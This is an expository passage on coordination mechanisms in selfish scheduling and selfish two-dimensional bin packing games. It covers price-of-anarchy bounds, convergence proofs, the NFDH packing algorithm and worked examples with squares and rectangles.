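Immorlica and colleagues compared several rules, considering only pure equilibria and breaking ties consistently. The table gives their results for identical machines and for machines with different speeds, where a job of length p takes time p/s on a machine of speed s.

| Order on every machine | Identical machines | Machines with different speeds |
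|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 2 − 1/m | order log m |
| Longest first | 4/3 − 1/(3m) | between 1.52 and 1.59 |
| Random | 2 − 2/(m + 1) | order log m / log log m |

The value for shortest-first follows from the first case of the proof above. For any common order, the last job finishes by OPT + (1 − 1/m) · p, which is at most (2 − 1/m) · OPT because p is at most OPT. Shortest-first can reach this bound because it schedules the longest job last, after the other jobs have spread out evenly. With jobs of lengths 1, 1 and 2 on two machines, the two short jobs take separate machines, and the long job finishes at time 3 instead of the optimal 2. Wang and Zhang nevertheless used a shortest-first order in packing, where it corresponds to a way of dividing a bin's cost.

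Immorlica and colleagues proved that when machines have different speeds, the price of anarchy of any deterministic order grows no faster than log m. Suppose an equilibrium has a makespan of k · OPT. The fastest machine can run any job within OPT, so it must be busy until at least (k − 1) · OPT, or the job that finishes last would move there. For each number r below k, let g(r) be the largest number such that the g(r) fastest machines are all busy until at least (k − r) · OPT.

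Each of these machines spends at least 2 · OPT on jobs that finish after (k − r − 2) · OPT. The fastest machine outside the group of g(r + 3) is free before (k − r − 3) · OPT, yet none of those late jobs moves there, so it would need more than OPT to run any of them. The optimal schedule must therefore run all these jobs on the g(r + 3) fastest machines, in half the time the smaller group spends on them. The larger group needs at least twice the total speed of the smaller one, and since the machines it adds are no faster, it has at least twice as many members. The number of busy machines thus at least doubles whenever r rises by 3, so k is at most about 3 log₂ m.

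Longest-first does much better, because LPT has a constant ratio even when machine speeds differ. Christodoulou and colleagues cite bounds by Kovács that place this ratio between 1.54 and 1 + √3/3, or about 1.58. *Worst-Case Analysis of LPT Scheduling on Small Number of Non-Identical Processors* gives the exact ratios for three, four and five machines (about 1.38, 1.43 and 1.46), but the general value was still unknown in 2022. If a job's length can differ arbitrarily from machine to machine, longest-first has no finite bound.

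The jobs also reach the equilibrium quickly. Immorlica and colleagues let every job move once per round, in any order, to the machine that is currently best for it. The longest job reaches its final machine in the first round, the next-longest does in the second, and after at most n rounds no job can do better by moving. This bound holds for longest-first on both kinds of machines.

### Doing without delays

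If jobs never randomize, longest-first needs no delays to achieve the ratio of 4/3 − 1/(3m) in the table above. The delays rule out mixed equilibria like the one with colliding jobs. Kollias asked whether a better choice of orders could rule out these equilibria while every machine runs its jobs without delay or interruption.

It cannot when there are three or more machines. We take m jobs of length 1, ranked by name. When two of these jobs are on the same machine, each machine runs either the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked one first, so at least two machines must use the same order. We set aside two such machines and assign one job to each of the others. Those that run higher ranks first get the highest-ranked jobs, and those that run lower ranks first get the lowest-ranked jobs.

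Two jobs remain, and each chooses between the two machines set aside with equal probability. One has priority on both machines and always finishes at time 1. The other has an expected finishing time of 3/2. On any other machine, it would run after the job already there and finish at 2. So this is an equilibrium with an expected makespan of 3/2, while longest-first with delays guarantees less than 4/3.

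As the number of machines m grows, larger groups of machines must order larger groups of jobs the same way, and the collisions get worse. Kollias showed that the price of anarchy of every mechanism without delays or interruptions grows at least in proportion to log log m / log log log m. For two machines the lower bound is 7/6, which longest-first with delays achieves. Changing the order alone therefore cannot improve on longest-first with delays for any number of machines. Christodoulou and colleagues had conjectured that no mechanism of any kind can, and they describe Kollias's result as a partial answer.

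### Orders that differ, and jobs with other aims

*Congestion Games with Resource-Dependent Priority Lists* (Vijayalakshmi, Schröder and Tamir, 2019) showed that on m identical machines, a pure equilibrium always exists and the price of anarchy is 2 − 1/m, even if the machines have different priority lists. If we list the jobs of an equilibrium by starting time, list scheduling reproduces the schedule, so Graham's bound applies. However, the best equilibrium can be as bad as the worst, and it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose makespan is within any factor below 2 − 1/m of the best equilibrium's.

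If the machines also differ in speed, there may be no pure equilibrium. Vijayalakshmi and colleagues give an example with five jobs and three machines, one of them twice as fast as the other two. A job of length 9.25 keeps switching between the fast machine and a slow one. When it is on the fast machine, the other jobs arrange themselves so that it finishes at 18.75, but it could finish at 18.5 on the slow one, so it moves. The others then rearrange so that it could finish at 18.25 on the fast machine, and it moves back. Deciding whether a given game of this kind has an equilibrium is NP-complete.

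Jobs can also keep switching machines forever when the machines are identical and use the same rule, if the order of two jobs depends on which other jobs are present. Kollias gave an example with two machines and jobs of lengths 1, 1, 2 and 2. When a machine has only a 1 and a 2, the 2 runs first. When it has both 1s and a 2, one particular 1 runs first. Suppose each machine has a 1 and a 2, so both 1s finish at time 3. The favoured 1 moves to the other machine and finishes at time 1. This delays the other 1 to time 4, so it moves to the machine the favoured 1 left and finishes at time 3. Each machine again has a 1 and a 2, and the cycle restarts.

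Some jobs care more about beating their competitors than about their own finishing time. In high-frequency trading, for instance, only the first trade may earn a profit. Lavie and Tamir (2025), in *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities*, study jobs whose first aim is to rank as high as possible by finishing time. Suppose two jobs of length 1, *a* and *b*, choose between two machines that both run *a* before *b*. If they share a machine, *b* finishes second, so it moves to the empty machine and ties with *a*. But *a* then follows, because it still finishes at time 1 and pushes *b* back into second place, so no assignment is stable.

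Giving the two machines opposite orders solves the problem in this case. If one machine runs *a* first and the other runs *b* first, each job can stay where it has priority, and neither gains by moving. Lavie and Tamir developed this into a mechanism that guarantees an equilibrium on two identical machines. In general, though, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete for such jobs, even if all lengths are 1 or 2.

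Longest-first also gives jobs a reason to exaggerate their length. Immorlica and colleagues point out that a job can gain priority by padding itself with empty computing cycles. In the example with lengths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the last job finishes at time 7. If it padded itself to length 3.1, it would run first and finish at about time 3.1.

### When a job's length depends on its starting time

In some applications, waiting changes how long a job takes. A delayed response to a cyberattack may leave more to repair, while a later task may go faster because of what was learned from earlier ones. Borenstein and Tamir model both cases in *Coordination Mechanisms with Time-Dependent Processing Times*. If waiting makes a job longer, its length is b + at when it starts at time t, where a is the job's rate of change. If waiting makes it shorter, its length is b − at, down to some minimum.

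With a common priority order, the equilibria are still exactly the schedules that greedy list scheduling can produce, because each job's finishing time depends only on the jobs ahead of it. But the greedy algorithm's approximation ratio no longer holds, because the total amount of work now depends on the schedule.

If every job's processing time grows with its start time at the same rate a, a job that starts at time t finishes at (1 + a)t + b, where b is its processing time if it starts at time zero. Each job in a queue therefore multiplies the delay before it by 1 + a. With n jobs on m identical machines, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to (1 + a)^(n/m).

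For example, suppose there are two machines, three long jobs with length 15 + t and four short jobs with length 1 + t, where t is the job's start time. If two long jobs have the highest priority, they run first, one on each machine, and finish at 15. Two short jobs follow on each machine and finish at 31 and 63. The third long job has the lowest priority, so it starts at 63 and finishes at 141. In an optimal schedule, the four short jobs run first on one machine and finish at 1, 3, 7 and 15, and a long job then finishes at 45. The other two long jobs run on the other machine and finish at 15 and 45.

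The remedy is to run the jobs in increasing order of b. In the example, the short jobs go first on both machines and finish at 1 and 3. Two long jobs follow and finish at 21, and the third long job finishes at 57. For any number of jobs, this order keeps the price of anarchy at or below (2m + am − 1)/(m + a). This bound is 5/3 in the example and never exceeds 2 + a.

For jobs that shrink, the outcome depends on the shrinking rate a. On machines of speed 1, a job with a at most 1 never finishes earlier by starting later. In this case, the price of anarchy stays constant even if the machines use different orders. In any schedule, the jobs that finish by time OPT take up at most m · OPT of machine time. The jobs that finish after OPT start later than they do in the optimal schedule, so they are no longer than in that schedule, and their total length is also at most m · OPT. All jobs together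 therefore take at most 2m · OPT instead of m · OPT, which raises the list-scheduling bound from 2 − 1/m to 3 − 1/m.

A common order lowers this bound slightly, to 3 − 2/m, and giving priority to the jobs that shrink most slowly lowers it to 2. Running jobs in decreasing order of b/a lowers it further, to the larger of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and 2 − 1/m, provided the job that finishes last has not shrunk to its minimum length.

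If a is greater than the machine's speed, a job can finish earlier by starting later, and the game may then have no equilibrium when the machines use different priority orders. For example, suppose machine 1 has speed 1 and runs job *u* first, while machine 2 has speed 1/2 and runs job *v* first. A job that starts at time t has length 24 − 1.5t if it is *u* and 8 − 1.5t if it is *v*, but never less than 3.

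Initially, job *u* is on machine 1, finishing at 24, and job *v* is on machine 2, finishing at 16. Job *u* moves behind *v* on machine 2, because by time 16 it has shrunk to length 3 and can finish at 22. Job *v* then moves to the empty machine 1 and finishes at 8. With *v* gone, *u* would start immediately at its full length and finish at 48, so it returns to machine 1, where it has priority. This delays *v* until 27, so *v* returns to machine 2, and the cycle repeats.

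Three jobs on two identical machines can also have no equilibrium when job lengths can change, although an equilibrium always exists on identical machines when lengths are fixed. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if only three of the jobs have lengths that change.

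## A packing algorithm as the test of which moves are allowed

In the scheduling games, a machine takes every job that chooses it, so its rule only has to determine when each job finishes. But a bin can run out of room, so its rule must also determine which sets of items fit. Checking this takes a single addition when the items are one-dimensional. It is computationally hard in the game of Fernandes and colleagues, where the items are rectangles and the bins are unit squares.

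### Why area does not settle what fits

The rectangles must lie parallel to the sides of the bin and cannot overlap or be rotated. Their total area is a poor guide to whether they fit. A rectangle 1 wide and 0.1 high and another 0.1 wide and 1 high have a total area of 0.2, but they cannot share a bin, because one spans the full width and the other the full height.

Area is more informative when all the items are squares. Moon and Moser proved in 1967 that squares with a total area of at most 1/2 always fit into a unit square, as Gurunathan, Kleist and Scheffer (2021) recount in *Packing Squares into a Disk with Optimal Worst-Case Density*. The bound cannot be higher, since two squares with sides slightly over 1/2 do not fit together. Squares with a total area above 1 never fit, but when the total is above 1/2 and no more than 1, area alone does not determine whether they fit. Two squares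 of side 0.6 do not fit, although their total area is 0.72, while one square of side 0.6 and sixteen of side 0.2 fit with a total area of 1.

For rectangles, the problem is at least as hard as PARTITION. The argument for one-dimensional items carries over if the numbers sum to 2B and each number a becomes a rectangle of width a/B and height 1/2. The total area is then 1, so the rectangles fit into one bin only as two complete rows, which correspond to the two bins in the one-dimensional argument. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth (2020), in *Framework for ∃ℝ-Completeness of Two-Dimensional Packing Problems*, credit Alt with a simple reduction from PARTITION that works whether or not the rectangles may rotate.

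Leung, Tam and colleagues (1990) proved in *Packing squares into a square* that the problem is strongly NP-complete even when all the items are squares. They reduced from 3-PARTITION, the problem of dividing 3m numbers into m groups of three with equal sums. NP-completeness also means that a proposed placement is quick to check. This may not hold for polygons that can rotate freely. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed that some versions of that problem are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Most researchers believe such problems are outside NP.

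For example, the numbers 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 give rectangles of height 1/2 and widths 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose five of them share a bin, with the two 0.4s in one row and three 0.3s in the other, while the last 0.3 is alone. The rows have gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, so the last rectangle fits into neither. It would fit if the bin were repacked with one 0.4 and two 0.3s in each row, and the game allows repacking. The agent therefore cannot tell from the gaps whether a move is possible, and has to solve the packing problem for the whole set.

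### The game with an algorithm as the test

Fernandes and colleagues therefore let a polynomial-time packing algorithm A, fixed in advance, decide what fits.

Let aᵢ be the area of item i, and let a configuration p = (p₁, …, pₙ) record the bin that each of the n items has chosen. R(k) is the set of items that chose bin k. For any set S of items, define

v(S) = the total area of S if A packs S into one bin, and 0 if A fails.

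In configuration p, item i pays

cᵢ(p) = aᵢ / v(R(pᵢ)), or an infinite amount if v(R(pᵢ)) = 0.

An item i in bin k gains by moving to bin ℓ when A can pack i together with the contents of ℓ and v(R(ℓ) ∪ {i}) > v(R(k)). A configuration is a Nash equilibrium under A when no item has such a move. If A accepts every bin in use, the payments add up to the number of these bins.

For a class of games, such as all games with square items, PoA(A) is the asymptotic price of anarchy, defined as in one dimension but over the equilibria under A. The optimum is still the fewest bins in any packing, including packings that A would reject. With the algorithm described next, PoA(A) is infinite for rectangles in general but at most 2.6875 for squares.

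If A always finds a packing when one exists, this is the original game. Otherwise, A must accept any single item in an empty bin, and its answer must depend only on which items are in the bin. An algorithm that sorts the items therefore needs a fixed rule for ties. In the example with six rectangles of height 1/2, an algorithm that fills one row and then the next succeeds if it takes the widths in the order 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, but fails if it takes both 0.4s first.

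### Next Fit Decreasing Height

The algorithm that Fernandes and colleagues analyse is Next Fit Decreasing Height, or NFDH. It packs items in horizontal rows called levels:

1. Sort the items from tallest to shortest.
2. Put the tallest item in the bottom left corner. Its height is the height of the first level.
3. Put each following item directly to the right of the previous one, as long as the level has enough width left.
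4. When an item is too wide for the remaining space, close the level for good and start a new one on top of it. The new level is as high as this item.
5. If the new level would stick out of the top of the bin, fail.

Suppose a bin contains one square of side 0.6 and some squares of side 0.2. NFDH fills it as follows.

| Level | From height | To height | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | the 0.6 and two 0.2s |
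| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | five 0.2s |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | five 0.2s |

All three levels use the full width. A thirteenth small square would need a fourth level, starting at the top edge of the bin, so NFDH fails to pack the set. Yet sixteen small squares fit, because the 0.4 by 0.4 empty area above the two small squares in the first level has room for four more.

First Fit Decreasing Height (FFDH), which *Survey on two-dimensional packing* describes alongside NFDH, can reopen closed levels because it puts each item on the lowest level with enough width left. That would not help here, since FFDH also keeps only one row of items per level. The Bottom-Left algorithm does not use levels. It takes the widest items first and places each as low as possible, and then as far left as possible. It would stack six small squares beside the large one and fit all sixteen. Its running time for n items is of order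 n², compared with n log n for NFDH and FFDH.

Even if the agents cooperate, they may need more bins than the optimum because NFDH rejects some packings that fit. Take N squares of side 0.6 and 16N squares of side 0.2, which fill N bins exactly. A bin can hold only one large square, and NFDH fits at most twelve small ones with it. At least 4N small squares are left over, and a bin without a large square holds at most 25 of them. Every packing that NFDH accepts therefore uses at least 1.16N bins, so even the best equilibrium uses at least 16 per cent more bins than the optimum. In the original game some equilibrium is always optimal, for the same reason as in one dimension.

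In return, an agent can quickly find its best move by running NFDH once for each other bin. At most n bins are in use, so about n² runs are enough to check whether a whole packing is stable. The charges for each bin are also easy to compute, and NFDH gives an actual placement of the bin's contents.

A theorem of Meir and Moser guarantees that NFDH packs any set of squares into a unit square if the largest has side s and the total area is at most s² + (1 − s)². For s = 0.6 this bound is 0.52, although NFDH packed a total area of 0.84 in the example. The bound is smallest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so NFDH accepts every set of squares with total area at most 1/2. These are the sets that Moon and Moser's theorem guarantees will fit.

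### Why the game always stops

If agents move one at a time and only when they gain, the game reaches a Nash equilibrium from any starting configuration, whichever algorithm A the designer picks. Fernandes and colleagues prove this by adapting Bilò's argument, replacing loads with areas.

We list the values v(R(k)) of all bins from largest to smallest, counting a bin as 0 if A rejects its contents. Suppose item i gains by moving from bin k to bin ℓ. Let x and y be the values of k and ℓ before the move, and let z be the value of ℓ afterwards. The item's cost after the move is finite, so A accepts the new contents of ℓ.

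- z is greater than x. If A accepted the old contents of k, the item used to pay aᵢ/x and now pays the smaller amount aᵢ/z. If A refused them, x was 0.
- z is greater than y. If A accepted the old contents of ℓ, then z = y + aᵢ. If A refused them, y was 0.

Let M be the larger of z and the new value of k. The other bins keep their values, so those with values of at least M stay at the front of the list. The entry right after them used to be smaller than M and is now M. The list has therefore risen in dictionary order. Finitely many items can form only finitely many such lists, and none can occur twice, so the moves must end.

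At that point A accepts every bin in use. An item in a refused bin could move to an empty bin and pay 1 instead of an infinite amount, because A accepts any single item.

The argument depends on agents moving one at a time. Suppose one bin holds the 0.6 square and eleven 0.2 squares, and two more 0.2 squares are each alone in a bin. Either of them could gain by moving to the first bin. If both move at once, that bin has thirteen small squares, NFDH cannot pack the set, and everyone in the bin pays an infinite amount.

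### When a departure makes the algorithm fail

The proof makes no assumption about the value of bin k after item i leaves. This matters because some algorithms can pack a set of items but fail to pack a subset of it. Murgolo (1984), in *On the Monotonicity of Certain Bin Packing Algorithms*, cites an example by Graham in which First Fit Decreasing uses more bins for part of a list than for the whole list.

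A list of 33 numbers shows how this can happen in the game. We turn each number into a rectangle of height 0.13 whose width is the number divided by 524, and use FFDH as the test, taking wider items first when heights are equal. Each bin has room for seven levels. The table shows how FFDH packs the list with and without the 46.

| Level | All 33 items | Without the 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 442, 46, 12, 12, 12 | 442, 37, 37 |
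| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 252, 252, 10, 10 | 252, 252, 12 |
| 5 | 252, 127, 127, 9, 9 | 252, 127, 127, 10 |
| 6 | 127, 127, 127, 106, 37 | 127, 127, 127, 106, 10, 10, 10 |
| 7 | 106, 106, 106, 85, 84, 37 | 106, 106, 106, 85, 84, 10, 10, 9 |
| 8 | | 9 |

Without the 46, both 37s go into the first level. The smaller items then go into gaps that they do not fill exactly, and the last 9 needs an eighth level.

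Suppose the 33 rectangles share one bin, and a second bin contains a single rectangle 0.91 wide and 1 high. Both bins have an occupied area of 0.91. The 46 is about 0.088 wide, so it fits beside the rectangle in the second bin and gains by moving there. FFDH then fails to pack the remaining 32 rectangles into the first bin. If one of the 9s moves to an empty bin, FFDH can pack the other 31. The sorted values go from (0.91, 0.91) to (0.9214, 0) and then to (0.9214, 0.8964, 0.0022), increasing in dictionary order with each move, as the proof requires.

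The final packing is stable, but it uses three bins, whereas the starting packing was optimal with two. In one dimension, profitable moves never raise the number of bins, so an authority that starts from a good packing ends with one at least as good. Under FFDH, the moves still converge, but the final packing can use more bins than the starting one.

Under NFDH, every subset of an accepted set is still accepted. Murgolo proved that Next Fit, the one-dimensional algorithm that keeps only its latest bin open, never uses more bins after items shrink or are removed. The same reasoning applies to levels. Suppose we remove an item and rerun NFDH. The first level starts with the same item as before or a later one in the sorted order. It then has room for everything that remains of the old first level, so the second level also starts with the same item or a later one, and so on. Later items are no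 taller, so no level is taller than before and the remaining items still fit.

### Fast checks, convergence and speed

A game may never converge even if agents can check each move quickly. In the scheduling game where machines have different speeds and priority lists, checking a move takes only a little arithmetic, yet a job can switch back and forth forever. The packing game converges because its cost rule makes every profitable move lead to a fuller bin.

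The convergence proof also applies to an exact packing algorithm that takes exponential time. The agents would still reach an equilibrium, but each might need an impractical amount of computing to find its next move.

Even with both properties, the number of moves may be large. The proof shows only that no division of the items into bins occurs twice, and ten items can be divided in 115,975 ways. A better bound needs a separate argument, which depends on the item sizes and the order in which the agents move.

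### How a weaker test changes the equilibria

Replacing exact packing with a weaker test can add equilibria by blocking some moves. It can also remove equilibria, because a packing is unstable if the test rejects the contents of any of its bins.

One square of side 0.6 and sixteen of side 0.2 show both effects. Suppose one bin holds the large square and twelve small ones, and another holds the remaining four. With exact packing, each of those four would move, since moving would cut its cost from 0.25 to 0.04/0.88, or about 0.05. NFDH blocks this move, and no other move is profitable, so this packing becomes an equilibrium even though it uses two bins when one is enough. The optimal packing, with everything in one bin, is stable under exact packing but has infinite costs under NFDH, so it is no longer an equilibrium.

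A test can also remove bad equilibria. Take rectangles of height 1 with widths 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which behave like the six items in the one-dimensional game. Exact packing allows a stable packing with three bins, one of which holds both 0.4s. Now suppose the algorithm divides each bin into compartments of widths 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and puts at most one item in each, with an exception only for items that are alone in a bin. The two 0.4s then cannot share a bin. As long as some 0.3 is outside the two bins with the 0.4s, at least one 0.3 gains by moving, so every stable packing is optimal and the worst equilibrium uses two bins instead of three.

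The compartments work only because they match the items on the list. With four rectangles of width 0.5, the algorithm rejects every pair, so the agents need four bins instead of two. A designer who must choose the test before knowing the items cannot count on this match.

Fernandes and colleagues point out that an upper bound on PoA(A) need not hold for exact packing, because exact packing may have bad equilibria that A rules out. A lower bound for exact packing does carry over to A if A accepts every bin of the bad equilibrium that proves it. That equilibrium is also stable under A, because A allows no moves that exact packing forbids. For example, NFDH accepts bins filled with a grid of equal squares, so bad equilibria made up of such bins remain equilibria under NFDH.

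For NFDH and squares, the upper bounds also hold for exact packing, because the proofs use only the occupied area. They show that if NFDH cannot fit another small enough square into a bin, the bin is already fairly full. If no method can fit the square, NFDH cannot either, so the bin is at least that full.

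## When the number of bins stays within a constant of the optimum

The reasoning behind the upper bounds for squares works for any test that refuses items only when a bin is already fairly full.

### The filling condition

Let A be a test and α a number between 0 and 1. A satisfies the filling condition with fraction α if, whenever A accepts a set S but rejects S together with one more item of area below α, the area of S is at least α.

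For one-dimensional items, with size in place of area, the usual test satisfies this condition with α = 1/2, because a bin that cannot fit an item smaller than 1/2 must have a load of more than 1/2.

Under the filling condition, at most one bin in any equilibrium has an occupied area below α. Suppose there were two such bins, B and C, with B at least as full as C. Every item in C has area below α, because the occupied area of C is below α. If A could pack one of these items into B, the item would pay less by moving, since B would then be fuller than C. This is impossible in an equilibrium, so A cannot pack the item into B. By the filling condition, the occupied area of B is then at least α, a contradiction.

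An equilibrium with n bins therefore has n − 1 bins with an area of at least α each. The total area of the items is at least α(n − 1), and it is at most OPT, since no bin can hold more than an area of 1. So

n ≤ OPT/α + 1,

and the price of anarchy is at most 1/α. Fernandes and colleagues use this argument for rectangles and squares. Kohayakawa, Miyazawa and Wakabayashi (2017), in *A tight lower bound for an online hypercube packing problem*, use it for cubes in any number of dimensions.

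The proof uses the cost rule only to show that the item from C would pay less in B. Proportional shares guarantee this because an item's share is smaller in a fuller bin. Equal shares would also work if B is the bin with at least as many items. But if each item paid the same amount in every bin, no item would have a reason to move. A packing with one tiny item per bin would then be stable under the same test, and the ratio would be unbounded.

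The filling condition alone gives a planner who runs First Fit with A as the test the same bound as it gives selfish items, since First Fit opens a new bin only after A has rejected the item for every open bin.

### Rectangles that leave bins nearly empty

For rectangles in general, the condition fails for every α, because a nearly empty bin may have no room for a long, thin item. Fernandes and colleagues built a bad equilibrium from such items, with k bins numbered from 1 to k. Bin i contains a slab 1 wide and 1/2^i high, and a post 1/2^i wide and 1 − 1/2^i high. The slab spans the whole width, so the post has to stand on top of it, and together they fill the bin's height. The table shows the case k = 4.

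| Bin | Slab (width × height) | Post (width × height) | Occupied area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 1 × 1/4 | 1/4 × 3/4 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 1 × 1/8 | 1/8 × 7/8 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 1 × 1/16 | 1/16 × 15/16 | 0.121 |

No item gains by moving:

- A slab does not fit into any other bin in use, because the slab and post there already take up the full height.
- A post does not fit into a bin with a lower number, because the slab there is thicker than the one it stands on now.
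- A post does fit into a bin with a higher number, but it would pay more there. The total area in bin j is less than 2/2^j. If j is greater than i, this is at most 1/2^i, which is the area of the slab that now shares bin i with the post.

For example, the post in bin 2 pays about 0.43 and would pay about 0.44 in bin 3.

Two bins are enough for any k. The slabs can be stacked in one bin, since their heights add up to less than 1, and the posts can stand side by side in the other. The equilibrium uses k bins, so the ratio is k/2, which is unbounded. The optimum here is only 2, but adding m squares of side 1 raises it to m + 2 and the equilibrium to m + k, so the asymptotic price of anarchy is also unbounded.

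A better packing algorithm would not help, because the equilibrium is stable under exact packing. It is also stable under NFDH, which puts the post on the first level and the slab on the second.

Colour, like shape, can also keep an item out of a nearly empty bin. *On Colorful Bin Packing Games* (2017) studies one-dimensional coloured items, where two items of the same colour may not be next to each other in a bin. A bin holding only one tiny red item therefore cannot take another red item. The price of anarchy and the price of stability both equal 3 with two colours, but both are unbounded with three or more, so even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

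### Rectangles with short sides

The slabs and posts cause trouble because each is long in one direction. Suppose instead that every rectangle has width and height at most 1/m, for some whole number m ≥ 2. Fernandes and colleagues cite a theorem of Epstein and Levy that NFDH then satisfies the filling condition with α = ((m − 1)/m)².

To see why, suppose NFDH can pack a set L into a bin but fails when we add a rectangle r. If we include the level that would stick out of the bin in the failed run as the last level, the levels have a total height of more than 1. The first level is at most 1/m high, so the later levels have a total height of more than 1 − 1/m.

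NFDH closes a level only when the next item is too wide for the remaining space. That item is at most 1/m wide, so the items in each closed level have a total width of more than 1 − 1/m. Each of them is at least as tall as the next level, so their total area is at least 1 − 1/m times that level's height. Summing over the closed levels gives a total item area of more than (1 − 1/m)².

If this count includes r, which is not in L, we replace r with the first item of the next level. Each later level then loses its first item and gains the first item of the level after it. Each level and the item that did not fit on it had a total width of more than 1, so the total is still more than 1 − 1/m after losing one item. The area of L alone is therefore more than (1 − 1/m)².

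When all sides are at most 1/m, the price of anarchy under NFDH is thus at most (m/(m − 1))². The bound is 4 for sides up to 1/2, 2.25 for sides up to 1/3 and about 1.23 for sides up to 1/10. These bounds also hold for exact packing. In one dimension, the same reasoning gives a bound of m/(m − 1) for items of size at most 1/m, so adding a second dimension squares the bound.

### Squares of any size

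Squares need no limit on their size. The theorem of Meir and Moser gives the filling condition directly. In its general form, it concerns squares whose largest side is ℓ and a rectangle of width b and height h, both at least ℓ. NFDH packs the squares into the rectangle if their total area is at most

ℓ² + (b − ℓ)(h − ℓ).

Suppose a bin with contents S refuses a square y with a side below 1/2. If S includes a square with a side of at least 1/2, then S has an area of at least 1/4. Otherwise, let ℓ be the largest side among S and y. The theorem, applied to the unit square, implies that S and y have a total area of more than ℓ² + (1 − ℓ)². Since y has an area of at most ℓ², S has an area of more than (1 − ℓ)², which is at least 1/4. So α = 1/4, and the price of anarchy for squares is at most 4.

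Much less is guaranteed to fit if each square must be placed permanently on arrival. The method in *Online Square-into-Square Packing* (Fekete and Hoffmann, 2016) always fits squares with a total area of up to 11/32, or about 0.34, instead of 1/2.

Fernandes and colleagues lower the bound from 4 to 43/16 = 2.6875 by treating squares of different sizes separately. They call a square big if its side is more than 1/2, medium if it is more than 1/3 but at most 1/2, and small otherwise. Their main lemma is that if a bin has no big square and NFDH cannot add a small square to it, the occupied area is at least 4/9.

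The proof assumes that the contents X have an area below 4/9 and derives a contradiction in each case:

- X cannot have four or more medium squares, because four already cover more than 4/9.
- If X has no medium squares, all sides are at most 1/3, and X and y together have an area below 4/9 + 1/9. By the theorem, NFDH would have packed them.
- If X has one or two medium squares, they are all on the first level. Let x be the height of that level and r the largest side among the squares above it. NFDH fails in the region above the first level, which is 1 wide and 1 − x high, so by the theorem the squares meant for this region have an area of more than r² + (1 − r)(1 − x − r). The first level adds at least x², even after leaving out y. The sum is at least 4/9 for all x up to 1/2 and all r up to 1/3.
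- If X has three medium squares, two of them are on the first level and the third starts the second. A similar calculation for the region above these two levels again gives at least 4/9.

The value 4/9 cannot be improved. A bin with four squares of side just over 1/3 is barely more than 4/9 full, and NFDH cannot add a square of side 1/3.

In an equilibrium, at most two bins without a big square are less than 4/9 full. At most one such bin has a small square, by the same argument as for the filling condition. At most one has only medium squares, because such a bin has at most three squares and NFDH can always pack a fourth.

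Under NFDH, both exceptions can occur together. Suppose one bin has a square of side 1/2, and another has three squares of side just over 1/3 and two of side 1/6. The square of side 1/2 would gain by joining the other bin, but it can't do so under NFDH because one of the smallest squares would need a third level, and there is not enough height for one. Exact packing would allow the move, by putting the four largest squares in the corners and the two smallest in a gap between them.

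It remains to count the bins. Let b be the number of bins with a big square, and let c be the number of other bins, leaving out the two exceptions. Big squares cannot share a bin in any packing, so b is at most OPT. Bins with a big square are at least 1/4 full and the c other bins are at least 4/9 full, so

b/4 + 4c/9 ≤ OPT.

Solving for c gives c ≤ (9/4) · OPT − (9/16) · b, and therefore

b + c ≤ (9/4) · OPT + (7/16) · b ≤ (43/16) · OPT.

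The equilibrium uses at most 43/16 times the optimal number of bins, plus two. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the same bound holds if NFDH is replaced by any test that satisfies the 4/9 lemma and accepts every set of four medium squares.

### A bad equilibrium for squares

The lower bound comes from an equilibrium in which each size of square has its own bins. If squares have sides just over 1/i, at most i − 1 of them fit side by side, so a bin holds at most (i − 1)² of them. A bin with that many is about ((i − 1)/i)² full, which is 1/4 for i = 2 and 4/9 for i = 3.

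Suppose every bin in use holds as many squares of a single size as possible. A square cannot move to a bin with squares of its own size or smaller, because nothing as large as those squares fits there. It may fit into a bin with larger squares, but it would not gain. If its side is just over 1/j and the larger squares have sides just over 1/i, the new bin would be fuller than its present one only if

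((i − 1)/i)² + 1/j² > ((j − 1)/j)².

This simplifies to 2i² > (2i − 1)j. But j is at least i + 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2i² + i − 1, which is larger than 2i². The inequality is therefore false, and the packing is stable.

An optimal packing can mix the sizes. Fernandes and colleagues put one square of side just over 1/2 into each bin, then as many as possible of side just over 1/3, and so on down to just over 1/13. They fill the remaining area with tiny squares.

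| Side just over | Squares per optimal bin | Squares per equilibrium bin | Equilibrium bins per optimal bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 4 | 0.750 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 9 | 0.222 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 1/7 | 5 | 36 | 0.139 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 49 | 0.041 |
| 1/13 | 5 | 144 | 0.035 |
| tiny squares | area of 0.049 | area of 1 | 0.049 |

The last column adds up to slightly more than 2.3604. Continuing with sizes down to 1/43 raises the total to at least 2.3634. NFDH accepts all the equilibrium bins, so the price of anarchy lies between 2.3634 and 2.6875 under both NFDH and exact packing.

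The continuation comes from *Bounds for online bounded space hypercube packing* (Epstein and van Stee, 2004), which studies a different problem, online packing with only a fixed number of bins open at a time. If many squares of one size arrive, then many of the next size, and so on, an algorithm with this limit has to pack almost every square with others of its own size, so it produces nearly the same bins as the selfish squares do.

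Epstein and van Stee also used linear programs and a computer search to show that, in this kind of list, the squares from one optimal bin can never account for more than 2.3692 single-size bins. Closing most of the gap between 2.3634 and 2.6875 therefore requires a different kind of equilibrium or a better upper bound.

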